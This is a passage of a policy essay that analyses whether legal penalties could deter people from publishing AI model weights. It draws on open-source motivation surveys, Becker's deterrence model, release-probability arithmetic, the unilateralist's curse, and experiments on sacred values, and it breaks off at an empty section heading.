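Manifestos give less space to enjoyment and reputation than to freedom, but surveys of open-source programmers suggest they matter a great deal. In *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 programmers from 287 projects in 2001 and 2002. About 87% received no direct payment for their project, but about 40% counted as paid when the definition included working on it during office hours with a supervisor's knowledge. Volunteers spent more than a day a week on open-source work. More than 61% of respondents said the project was at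 least as creative as anything they had ever done, and this sense of creativity was the strongest influence on their effort.

Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, put similar questions to 242 contributors in 2020. The shares who agreed that each motive applied to them were:

| Motive | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Learning | 93% |
| Fun | 91% |
| Altruism | 85% |
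| Kinship with other contributors | 80% |
| Career | 67% |
| Pay | 28% |

Respondents could agree with as many motives as they liked, so the figures don't show which motive they would follow if two conflicted. Nearly half came through a link on Twitter, which probably over-represented enthusiasts. Both surveys also covered ordinary software, whose authors rarely face legal risk.

*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026), a review that pooled 41 such studies, found that enjoyment and other inner motives had no stronger link to effort than outside rewards did. It found no sign that money reduces enjoyment. Reputation was linked to effort mainly on platforms that have a system for displaying it. Hugging Face shows how many people have liked and downloaded each model, so it could perhaps weaken this motive by hiding the counts for models it disapproves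 of.

AI developers also care about their reputations. A member of BigScience told Linåker and colleagues that people release models "to get recognition and to shape the narrative" about who does the best work. A leader of the deepfake project told Widder and colleagues that he wouldn't feel particularly bad if someone misused his software, but that it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. Concern for his reputation could restrain him where concern about harm did not, although someone who publishes under a false name has less reputation to lose.

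Programmers who mainly want to learn, have fun and impress their peers can do that on another project, so even a modest penalty might deter them. A technical obstacle is a less reliable deterrent, because some of them will enjoy getting past it.

The table below lists judgements of whether a penalty, a technical obstacle or an argument could in principle change what someone with each motive does. These judgements are inferred from people's stated reasons, since none of the studies tested threats or arguments on anyone. Almost anyone may fear prison, whatever their beliefs, so the penalty column is about whether people would readily give up the motive itself to avoid trouble.

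| Motive | Penalty | Technical obstacle | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to run software for any purpose | Hardly: it looks like the kind of control they reject | Partly: it takes effort to remove, but they think people have a right to remove it | Partly: it must show that some harms outweigh the principle |
| Fear of concentrated power | Hardly: a threat may confirm the fear | Hardly, if companies keep an unrestricted version | Yes, if the limit also binds companies and governments |
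| Cultural pluralism | Partly: institutions have staff and funding to lose | Partly: most groups need a public model to start from | Yes, if existing models can serve their language or culture |
| Ownership of one's machine | Yes: they can alter a model at home without publishing it | Hardly: they see it as interference with their property | Yes: owning a computer is no reason to supply strangers |
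| Open science | Yes: most have jobs and grants at stake | Yes: a new model takes a great deal of computing | Yes, if researchers can get access in another way |
| Belief that release is inevitable | Yes: there is little point in suffering for something that will happen anyway | Yes: a long delay is evidence against the belief | Yes: it is partly a factual claim |
| Curiosity, skill and standing | Yes: other projects offer the same rewards | Partly: some will enjoy the challenge | Yes, especially from people whose respect they want |

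## How deterrence by cost is supposed to work

A government that threatens a penalty assumes that people weigh what they gain from an act against what they may lose. The economist Gary Becker published a model based on this assumption in 1968 (reprinted in Becker, *Crime and Punishment*, 1974). In the model, a person commits an offence if they expect it to bring more satisfaction than spending the same time and money on something else. Becker thought people became offenders because they stood to gain more or lose less than others, not because they had unusual minds.

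Becker counted an offender's gain as "monetary plus psychic", so the model has room for principle. For someone deciding whether to publish an AI model, the condition can take this form:

V + B > p × C

A person releases the model if V + B > pC. V is what the release itself is worth to them, for instance because they think everyone should have the model. B is the value of other benefits, such as reputation and enjoyment, p is the chance of a penalty, and C is the penalty's size. V, B and C have to be in the same unit, so V is the smallest payment for which the person would give up the release if the other benefits and the penalty did not matter to them.

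Suppose the penalty is $50,000. A developer who publishes under their own name and faces a 60% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $30,000. An anonymous developer who faces a 1% chance has an expected cost of $500. If the release is worth $10,000 to each of them, the named developer holds back and the anonymous one goes ahead. (This treats a risk as equal to its average cost. Someone who dislikes risk would find a 1% chance of losing $50,000 worse than a certain loss of $500, which is why people buy insurance.)

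A government would have to raise the penalty to $3 million for the anonymous developer to face the same expected cost of $30,000. Becker pointed out that catching people takes police, judges and juries, while a bigger fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders cared only about p multiplied by C, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few people and punish them severely. He thought this might explain why Britain and similar countries punished so harshly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries while convicting few offenders. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too severe, so raising C can lower p.

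### When the threat is too weak

A threat fails if V is very large. For someone who would need $1 million to give up a release, a 60% chance of a penalty deters only if the penalty exceeds about $1.7 million. Some people may treat releasing a model as a sacred value, one they refuse to trade for money, in which case V has no dollar amount to compare with the expected penalty. The model also assumes that a threat doesn't change V, but in some experiments on sacred values, material incentives hardened people's resistance.

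Becker finds that when punishment is expensive, as prison is, society should punish a group less if its members respond less to punishment. He was thinking of impulsive offenders, but the same logic applies to offenders who act on principle, because harsh sentences for people who won't change their behaviour are expensive and prevent little crime.

A threat also fails if p, the chance of being punished, is close to zero. Several things have to happen before anyone is punished, and their chances multiply. If investigators identify half of all releasers, half of those live in a country willing to prosecute, and courts convict 80% of the people they try, then p is 20%. One weak step is enough to make p small, however well the others work. How often investigators can identify an anonymous uploader is an empirical question, and the 1% in the example is only an illustration.

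Finally, the person may have too little to lose. Someone with $5,000 in savings loses little more than that to a $50,000 fine, unless the court can also take future earnings. Becker accepted that fines fail when the harm exceeds what the offender owns, and cited a study in which about half of those convicted of minor offences could not pay. He suggested letting people pay in instalments and using prison or probation for the rest. People with low earnings lose less in wages when they are imprisoned, but they lose their freedom like anyone else.

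### Being caught matters more than the sentence

In the release condition, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size, but real offenders seem to respond more to the chance. In *Deterrence* (2013), a review for economists, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that a larger or better-placed police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's companion review from 2013 by the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

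Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, describes the five studies of imprisonment that he found most convincing. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. They were arrested about 20% less often than similar people with one such conviction, but the cost of the sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Two other studies covered young people reaching the age at which they are tried in adult courts, which impose heavier penalties. Neither found a convincing drop in crime.

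The fifth study, a randomised trial, had the clearest result. People who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". The result suggests that a short sentence can deter people who would ignore a fine, provided they believe it will follow.

Becker knew that judges thought the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity. In his model, this is true only if offenders like taking risks. Nagin's more ordinary explanation is that someone who is arrested can lose their job and the respect of friends and family, whatever sentence follows. The NIJ adds that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, so many would not notice an increase.

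Both explanations fit committed releasers imperfectly. A developer might lose a job over an arrest, but some of the people whose opinion they value would probably admire them for it. Programmers who read licences closely may know the law better than burglars do, so a well-publicised increase in penalties could affect them more than Nagin's evidence suggests.

His evidence on policing also applies less readily to model releases than the slogan about certainty implies. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from officers whose presence prevents crimes, whom he calls sentinels, rather than from officers who catch offenders afterward. In one experiment, doubling patrols at places with a lot of crime cut calls to the police by 6% to 13%. He doubts that better investigation does much to raise the risk of arrest. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street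 crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. Uploading a model from home is more like fraud than robbery, since no passing officer would see it.

Most of the evidence also concerns the chance of arrest. Nagin says it does not show whether making punishment more likely after an arrest would deter anyone. This gap is serious for releasers, because a government may know exactly who published a model and still be unable to prosecute them if they are in another country.

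A higher risk deters people only if they notice it. The criminology article *Arrested Development* reports that several studies found no link between people's actual risk of punishment and the risk they believed they faced. Beliefs can change, though. In one study of young people that Nagin describes, boys who reached adulthood raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points, but they did not report committing less crime. A government that becomes better at tracing uploads would have to make sure that people hear about it.

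The speed of punishment may also affect deterrence. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is less sure that speed matters, since someone facing prison might reasonably prefer to get the sentence over with.

### From one person to two hundred

For most crimes, a government can be satisfied with a threat that stops nine out of ten offenders, but an agreement to keep a model private can fail if the threat doesn't stop even one person from releasing it.

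Suppose 200 people around the world could each publish a model above an agreed limit, and each has a chance q of doing so in a given year. (Nobody knows the real number.) The chance that one of them holds back is 1 − q. If they decide independently, the chance that all n of them hold back is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one release is whatever remains:

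1 − (1 − q)^n

The table gives the result for four cases. The last column shows the average wait for the first release if the risk stays the same from year to year.

| Who might release | Expected releasers in a year | Chance of at least one release in a year | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 2% each | 4 | 98% | 3 months |
| 200 people, 0.5% each | 1 | 63% | 12 months |
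| 200 people, 0.026% each | 0.05 | 5% | 19 years |
| 10 people, 20% each; the other 190 never | 2 | 89% | 5 months |

A penalty that cut each person's chance of releasing a model by three quarters, from 2% to 0.5%, would be impressively effective, but a release would still be more likely than not. To bring the risk of a release down to 5% a year, each person's chance has to fall to about one in 4,000. Even then, the chance of a release within ten years is about 40%.

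The last row is probably closer to reality, because people differ in how committed they are. Even if a threat completely stops 190 of the 200, a release within the year is still 89% likely if the other ten are committed and each keeps a 20% chance of releasing a model. Getting that down to 5% would mean cutting each committed person's chance to about 0.5%. A larger penalty for the whole group would reduce the risk further only if it made those ten less likely to release a model.

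These figures hold only if each person's decision is independent of everyone else's, which is often untrue. People read the same forums, depend on the same published models and hear about the same arrests. Suppose that in nine years out of ten some shared obstacle, such as a lack of any model worth releasing, stops everyone, and that in the tenth year each person has a 20% chance of releasing a model. The average chance per person is still 2%, but the chance of a release in any given year is only about 10%, instead of 98%. If all 200 always made the same choice, the chance would be 2%. Something that holds back the whole group at once therefore lowers the chance of a release much more than the same average reduction spread across separate decisions.

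The need for teamwork also lowers the risk. If a release takes 20 people with different skills, 200 people can form ten teams, which gives ten chances of a release rather than 200. This helps against replicators, but much less against people who alter or copy models, since they can work alone.

Influence that follows the first release doesn't affect the chance of that release. If one upload inspires ten imitators, or persuades everyone else that there is no longer any point in uploading the model, the limit has already failed. But the belief that somebody else will publish the model anyway can lower q from the start.

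### The most optimistic person decides

The formula gives the same answer when everyone involved means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who each want to act only if the act would benefit the world. None of them knows its true value, so each estimates it, with some random error. If any one of them can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether the act happens. The larger the group, the more likely someone's estimate is much too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

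The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem with auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the harm from an act equals the typical size of a person's error in judging it (one standard deviation). Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the act for a good idea, and among four people the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. If the act is twice as harmful, each person's chance of error falls to 2.3%, but among 200 people somebody will almost certainly make the mistake. This is close to the first row of the table, and it requires no malice or greed.

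Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the Cold War. They worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

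Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for well-meaning people to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Such people can share what they know before acting. They can assume that they are the most optimistic person in the group and demand a larger expected benefit, just as a careful bidder offers less than they think an item is worth. In one version of the model, the right margin is 0.54 standard deviations for two people and a full standard deviation for four. Or they can "comply in action, defy in thought", accepting the group's decision while continuing to disagree with it.

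A majority vote works well in their model, but they point out that choosing the voters is difficult. People who think a project is harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could do it would lean in favour. A poll of people who make uncensored models would have the same bias.

By this argument, a company's decision to withhold a model should make replicators think twice, because the company may know something about the danger that they don't. But the argument is based on the assumption that everyone acts for the common good, and a company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to withhold the model itself. Its restraint is therefore weaker evidence of danger than restraint by several universities would be.

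A penalty can partly correct the curse, because it also makes people demand a larger expected benefit before releasing. In the four-person example, a penalty that each person weighs as heavily as one standard deviation of error would cut the chance of a mistaken release from about 50% to 9%. But among 200 people, the chance would still be about 99%. The penalty deters people with doubts but not the most convinced, who in this model are also the most mistaken.

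Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its argument on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped. Neither reply settles the question, and both sides rely on famous cases rather than a systematic count. For AI models, a more important consideration is that anyone can keep using a published model for any purpose, whereas a leaked document has its effect once.

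### What a delay is worth

Penalties look almost useless in the table if the only aim is to prevent every release forever, but they look better if a late release is less harmful than an early one. Cutting each person's chance from 2% to 0.5% still leaves a 63% chance of a release within the year, but it raises the average wait from three months to twelve. Those nine extra months are more than the roughly five-month head start that Anthropic's restraint gave defenders in 2026.

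Deterrence can also help if it reduces the number of releases without preventing the first. Becker assumed that harm grows with the number of offences. This is mostly wrong for copies of a single model, since the first upload does nearly all the damage, but it is more plausible for different models. One may be good at hacking, another at chemistry, and a third may run on a cheap laptop. With one release a year instead of four, people who want to misuse models have fewer to choose from, and defenders have fewer to study.

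Delaying a release helps most against hacking, where defenders can use the time to make lasting repairs. Even where there is no defence to prepare, a delay keeps people safer until the release.

Becker includes the cost of police, courts and prisons in the losses from crime, along with the harm that offenders do. A government that prosecutes programmers to delay a model by nine months pays those costs. Researchers and small firms that would have used the model for ordinary work also wait nine months longer for it.

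## What experiments show about sacred values and material incentives

Most of the experiments in which incentives hardened resistance offered people money. Some participants rejected a concession more angrily when they were offered money for it, and one team found the same when it combined offers of money with threats of sanctions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and Iran, which are very different settings from the release of AI models.

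### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as "possessing infinite and transcendental significance" (quoted in Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues). People who hold such a value refuse to compare it with ordinary goods, let alone exchange it for them. Tetlock calls an exchange of something sacred for something secular, usually money, a taboo trade-off. Selling a child is an example. He calls a trade-off between two sacred things tragic, as when a surgeon has one donor organ and two dying patients. People find tragic trade-offs painful but accept that someone has to make them. When Tetlock's team proposed taboo trade-offs, participants were outraged, and some engaged in "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirmed their values.

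Sacred values need not be religious. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Gandhi, who made salt sacred in his campaign against British rule. The researchers found that people claimed slightly more sacred values, including some with no religious content, if they prayed and worshipped more often. Among Palestinian teenagers, the link was stronger in those who felt their people were in danger.

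In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca argue that protected values, their name for much the same thing as sacred values, are absolute rules about actions rather than judgements about results. According to Baron and Leshner's *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), people with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also think they should not buy shares in a company that cuts forests down, even if their purchase would change nothing. Lim and Baron found the same properties in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, along with anger when someone violated the value, and concluded that people were not just posturing.

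Researchers usually identify a sacred value with one survey question. They name a concession and ask whether it definitely needs to happen, is unobjectionable, is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or is wrong no matter how great the benefits. They count anyone who picks the last answer as holding the value sacred. Another method is to ask whether any sum of money would make a person switch sides. When Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues asked 334 Americans this, the average person refused any price on 22 of 31 statements. The full list included both belief in God and a preference for Macs over PCs, so this method probably classifies many merely stubborn preferences as sacred values.

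### Peace deals in the West Bank and Gaza

Most of the later work builds on experiments reported in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007). The researchers ran them within surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state; 535 Palestinian refugees, who claim a right to return to land that is now in Israel; and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

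Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise, but only some ruled it out no matter how much it would benefit their people. These moral absolutists, as the researchers called them, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees. The others strongly preferred not to compromise but might do so in extreme circumstances.

Each participant then judged one hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random from three kinds. A third saw a deal in which their own side made a concession in return for peace. Another third saw the same deal with a material benefit added. The rest saw a deal in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred, a concession the researchers designed to bring no practical gain. Each group took part in two such experiments, and the table shows one from each.

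| Group | Concession by their own side | Added material benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
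| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers measured anger and disgust at the deal and support for violent opposition to it. They also asked refugees whether they felt joy on hearing of a suicide attack.

A deal with an extra billion dollars a year is plainly better than the same deal without it, and participants who were not absolutists responded to added material benefits with less anger and less support for violence. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. This backfire effect occurred among settlers, students and refugees, and it appeared even when the added benefit was a life free of war or terrorism rather than cash. The article shows the size of the rise only as average scores on a chart, so it is hard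 to say how many people would have behaved differently.

Ginges and colleagues found that symbolic concessions calmed absolutists. Compared with the deal alone, adding a symbolic concession cut students' odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. It also cut the odds that a refugee would feel joy at a suicide attack by about half, and settlers' odds of intense support for violence fell to a quarter. Participants did not think a symbolic concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so their reactions probably did not come from a practical calculation about whether the other side could be trusted.

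*Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013) reports that material offers over the right of return also backfired among Palestinians who did not call it sacred. A value that a whole community treats as sacred may therefore affect members who would privately consider a deal. Ginges and colleagues had predicted that a bigger offer would cause more outrage, but each of their 2007 experiments compared only one size of offer with none. The closest thing to a test of size is another experiment described in the 2013 article. Palestinians thought it wrong for the family of a dead "martyr" to ask for compensation, and the more the family asked for, the more wrong they thought it.

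Leaders reacted much as the public did, but they wanted more than a symbolic gesture. In *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) put similar trade-offs to politicians and officials in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the researchers added American aid for rebuilding, he answered, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." An Israeli apology would be important to him, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, would consider two states if Palestinian factions recognised a Jewish one, but he also wanted borders that kept the country's main airport out of missile range. Both men were willing to discuss material terms once the other side had acknowledged what they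 held sacred.

As a historical parallel, Atran and colleagues cite Israel, which was desperately short of money at its founding but refused to discuss German compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany had publicly expressed contrition.

### Money and sanctions in Iran

In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) surveyed 75 Iranians online, in English, to see whether a recent political issue, Iran's nuclear programme, could become sacred. Half judged a deal in which Iran gave up the programme and the United States drastically cut its military aid to Israel. The other half judged the same deal with an added $40 billion for Iran from the European Union. Only eight people, or 11%, said that Iran should not give up the programme whatever the benefits. These eight predicted that Iranians would be angrier about the deal that included the money.

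Eight people, split between two versions of a question, is a very small sample. The researchers replied that a small sample can only give a significant result if the effect is large, and that they had reproduced a known finding in a new place. The first point doesn't help much, because when only large effects can pass the test, the ones that pass tend to be exaggerated.

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) followed this with a much larger survey in Farsi that added threats, reported in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. They asked 1,418 Iranians, a little over half of them living in Iran, about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up their nuclear energy programmes. One version also gave Iran $40 billion from the United Nations. Another warned that the UN would impose more sanctions if Iran refused.

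The 14% who held nuclear energy sacred reacted about equally badly to the money and the threat, so the researchers pooled the people who saw either version. They approved of the deal less and expected more public anger than those who judged the plain deal. Neither version changed the responses of everyone else. Even without the backfire, this is a problem for people who favour incentives, because $40 billion did not win over the uncommitted majority.

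In a parallel experiment with 579 Iranians, the researchers asked about nuclear weapons instead. About 13% held these sacred, but neither the money nor the threat made them angrier. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connected nuclear energy more closely with national respect and religious duty. The difference between energy and weapons is uncertain, though. Only 75 people held weapons sacred, and when the researchers compared the backfire in the two experiments directly, they found no difference in approval and only a borderline one in anger. At the least, people can call a value sacred without showing any backfire.

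Dehghani and colleagues note that Iran expanded its nuclear work as sanctions tightened, and they take this as real-world support for their findings. But governments expand such programmes for many reasons, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The agreement allowed some enrichment, so Iran's leaders could say they had not given up their right to it.

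### Pressure from other people

Sheikh, Ginges and Atran studied social pressure instead of money. They asked 1,200 Palestinians to rank eight values, including control over the borders and airspace of a future Palestinian state. Before the ranking, interviewers told some of them that Palestinians felt strongly about this control, and told others that Israelis felt they had to deny it. The 84% who held this control sacred ranked it about the same whatever they had heard.

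The rest moved it up by about one place after hearing of Palestinian support, and slightly more after hearing of Israeli opposition. An adversary's opposition thus seemed to strengthen the value in people who had not been committed to it. But they also moved it up by almost as much after a reminder of the separate dispute over refugees, so any reminder of a disputed national claim may have had this effect. The survey also included only about 190 uncommitted people, spread over five versions.

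The same researchers asked 555 Palestinians aged 11 to 19 whether, if Israel invaded, they would seriously think about making the pilgrimage to Mecca instead of staying to resist. Of those who held three core issues of the conflict sacred, 75% refused, compared with 61% of the others. When the alternative was training abroad to serve their country later, the figures were 65% and 56%. Both alternatives were honourable ways out, but most teenagers in each group refused them.

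### Paying people to sign away their beliefs

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) asked 43 American adults to choose between opposite statements in 62 pairs, ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". The participants could then sell their answers for real money. For each one, they could either refuse to sell or name a price between $1 and $100. If a dice roll was higher than their price, they won the amount rolled and had to sign a list that included the opposite statement.

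On average, participants sold 59% of their answers, though one sold 8% and at least one sold all of them. Most prices were $1, so people tended to sell an answer for almost nothing or refuse to sell it. The answers they most often kept concerned the sanctity of human life, especially children's. Six to fourteen months later, participants gave the same answer 96% of the time to statements on which they had refused to sell. They said they had chosen those answers based on right and wrong 73% of the time, compared with 28% for answers they had been willing to sell.

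Berns and colleagues paid each person the average over all 62 items, so refusing to sell one more answer for $50 meant giving up only about 80 cents. They argue that a higher limit would have changed little, because few people named prices close to $100. They may be right about a limit of $200, but their results are not reliable evidence about $100,000. Selling an answer also required little, since signing the list committed nobody to drinking Coke or killing someone.

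Participants sold more answers in the auction than they had earlier said they would when asked hypothetically, which suggests that surveys overstate how firmly people hold their values. The two aren't quite comparable, however, because the hypothetical question involved a real change, such as disavowing belief in God for life, while participants in the auction only had to sign.

Berns and colleagues also scanned the brains of 32 participants as they read the statements, before they knew about the auction. Statements that people later refused to sell produced more activity in areas that other researchers associate with moral judgement and recalling rules. Statements that they later put up for sale produced more activity in areas associated with weighing costs and benefits. The team concluded that people treat sacred values as rules. This evidence is indirect because brain areas have more than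 one function. Two other areas that the team expected to respond to an item's worth also showed no difference. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019) reached a similar conclusion from scans of men who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group. The men relied less on areas for deliberate control when the choice concerned a sacred value.

### A fine that parents treated as a price

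Money can also weaken a moral motive without making anyone angry. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, showed this at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late collections rose to about twice their earlier number and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine some weeks later.

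Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that before the fine, parents felt they were taking advantage of the teacher's goodwill. The fine let them treat the extra time as a service they could buy cheaply. Economists call this crowding out, because payment displaces the moral reason for doing something.

Crowding out and the backfire effect both make an incentive do the opposite of what it should, but crowding out weakens the moral motive while the backfire effect strengthens it. The parents felt less obliged to be on time and did what was convenient, whereas the settlers and refugees felt more strongly about their cause and became angrier. A day-care centre could probably get its parents to arrive on time again with a much larger fine. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), pupils collecting for charity raised less money on a 1% commission than with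 no pay, and more on 10% than on 1%. For someone defending a sacred value, however, the theory predicts that a larger offer will be more insulting.

So a person with mild scruples could treat a small fine as the price of permission, while the same fine could provoke a person with a sacred cause. Values that people call sacred can also weaken. Ruttan (2021) proposes that people who see companies use such values for profit do not rally to protect those values.

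### Values that yield to questions

Baron and Leshner doubted that people mean "no matter how great the benefits" literally. They ran seven experiments, each with between 46 and 63 people, most of them students, to test values that participants had called absolute. In one experiment, participants rejected 57% of a list of acts, such as felling an old forest or building a water system with lead pipes, whatever the benefits. When asked to think again, they could imagine a case that would justify about half of the acts they had rejected, but they then withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

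Another experiment had a larger effect. After participants wrote down a benefit that might justify each act, the share of those acts they ruled out absolutely fell from 48% to 34%. The share hardly changed for acts they had not had to think about. Most of the benefits were of the same kind as the harm, though, such as saving more members of a species by killing some. Tetlock's theory allows such trades of one sacred thing for another. Far fewer people thought of a benefit such as money.

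The probability of harm also mattered. Baron and Leshner asked about a genetically modified wheat that might kill a few people or wipe out a plant species. Participants who said they would accept it only if it did no harm still approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. They approved it about 8% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten. An absolute rule would forbid the wheat in both cases. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", and recommend this kind of questioning to negotiators.

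Tetlock also thinks people compromise on sacred values more easily than they claim. In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003), he argues that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. For example, some opponents of a market in human organs soften when they hear that it is the only way to save lives and that the poor would be protected. The organs would still be for sale, but these people could now say they were trading one sacred value for another and keep their self-respect.

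Ginges and colleagues answer that such experiments mostly involved students and unrealistic scenarios, while theirs concerned the participants' own homes and holy places. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran add that people have burned themselves alive for nations and gods. That reply is fair but limited, because people who die for a cause are a tiny minority of those who call it sacred. Tanner and Medin (2004) raise a different objection in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*. Most people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains, but people with strong protected values did not. Tanner and Medin changed only the wording and gave no new moral reason, so their result does not contradict Tetlock's.

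The two sides may be describing different people who give the same survey answer. A student who has never thought about lead pipes and a refugee whose family lost its house can both choose "no matter how great the benefits", but only the student is likely to reconsider after a few minutes' thought.

### From anger to action

Almost all these experiments measured what people said about imaginary deals, and some measured only how angry they thought others would be. Baron and Leshner warn that their results do not predict behaviour, since people often break rules they sincerely hold. The same caution applies to the backfire effect. A settler who tells an interviewer that a billion dollars a year is an insult may react differently when a government offers to pay for a new house.

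The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran list replications of the backfire effect in Iran, in Indonesia over Islamic law, and in India over disputes between Hindus and Muslims. At least one of Atran, Ginges and Douglas Medin, all co-authors of the 2007 study, worked on each. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a replication by a sceptical team would be stronger evidence than another by the same group. The disputes studied also concern religion or national survival, often with a history of violence. A 2026 review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, declines to extend findings about sacred values to all religious or ideological commitments.

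Researchers have tested many offers but very few threats, which is the biggest gap for a government that relies on punishment. Only the larger Iranian study included a threat. It was against a whole country, and roughly 60 people who held the programme sacred saw it. Nobody in any of these experiments faced a personal penalty for refusing.

Even if a threat really makes someone angrier, it may not change what they do. Suppose a release is worth $10,000 to someone, and anger at a threatened penalty raises that to $20,000. If the expected cost of the penalty is $30,000, they still hold back. If it is only $500, they are more eager to release than they would have been without the threat. A threat is therefore most likely to encourage a release when the chance of punishment is small. The experiments cannot show whether a real prison sentence would stop someone who would not give up a value at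 any price.

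## Whether openness is a sacred value for AI releasers

Some releasers talk about openness much as others talk about sacred values. In its 2021 case for publishing a model like GPT-3, EleutherAI objected to "censoring" the study of language models and compared the alarm about them to "security theatre". Lee and colleagues found that some members of r/LocalLLaMA thought "safety" was a pretext for laws that would give a few companies control. These members pointed to SB-1047, a Californian bill whose "kill switch" requirement they thought incompatible with publishing weights.

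Experiments on sacred values suggest that people who hold a value sacred refuse any price for it, get angry when someone offers one, and care little how much harm or good is at stake. These are better signs than strong language, because people often claim a right and then settle for money.

### Refusing any price

There seems to be no public record of anyone offering a committed releaser money to withhold a model. The closest evidence is what releasers have done when openness conflicted with their other interests.

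EleutherAI made a small trade of this kind when it delayed the free download of GPT-NeoX-20B for its donors' sake, and two of its best-known members later joined OpenAI. Neither case shows clearly whether openness was sacred to them, because EleutherAI would have had no model to release without the donated chips, and people who change jobs can stop releasing models without changing their minds. Still, people who thought any compromise on openness was wrong would probably have refused both the delay and the jobs. They would also refuse to back down under a threat, but Heretic's developer gave in to one over a single model while continuing with others.

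Many members of r/LocalLLaMA earn money from open models by adapting them for businesses or installing them on a company's own machines. They accepted that companies such as Meta had commercial reasons for publishing weights, as long as both sides benefited. This doesn't show that they would give up openness for money. But the forum's pragmatists did not treat openness as an absolute rule, because they judged restrictive licences by their practical effect. They accepted limits on commercial use because few people would ever earn enough from a model to reach them.

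### Anger at the offer

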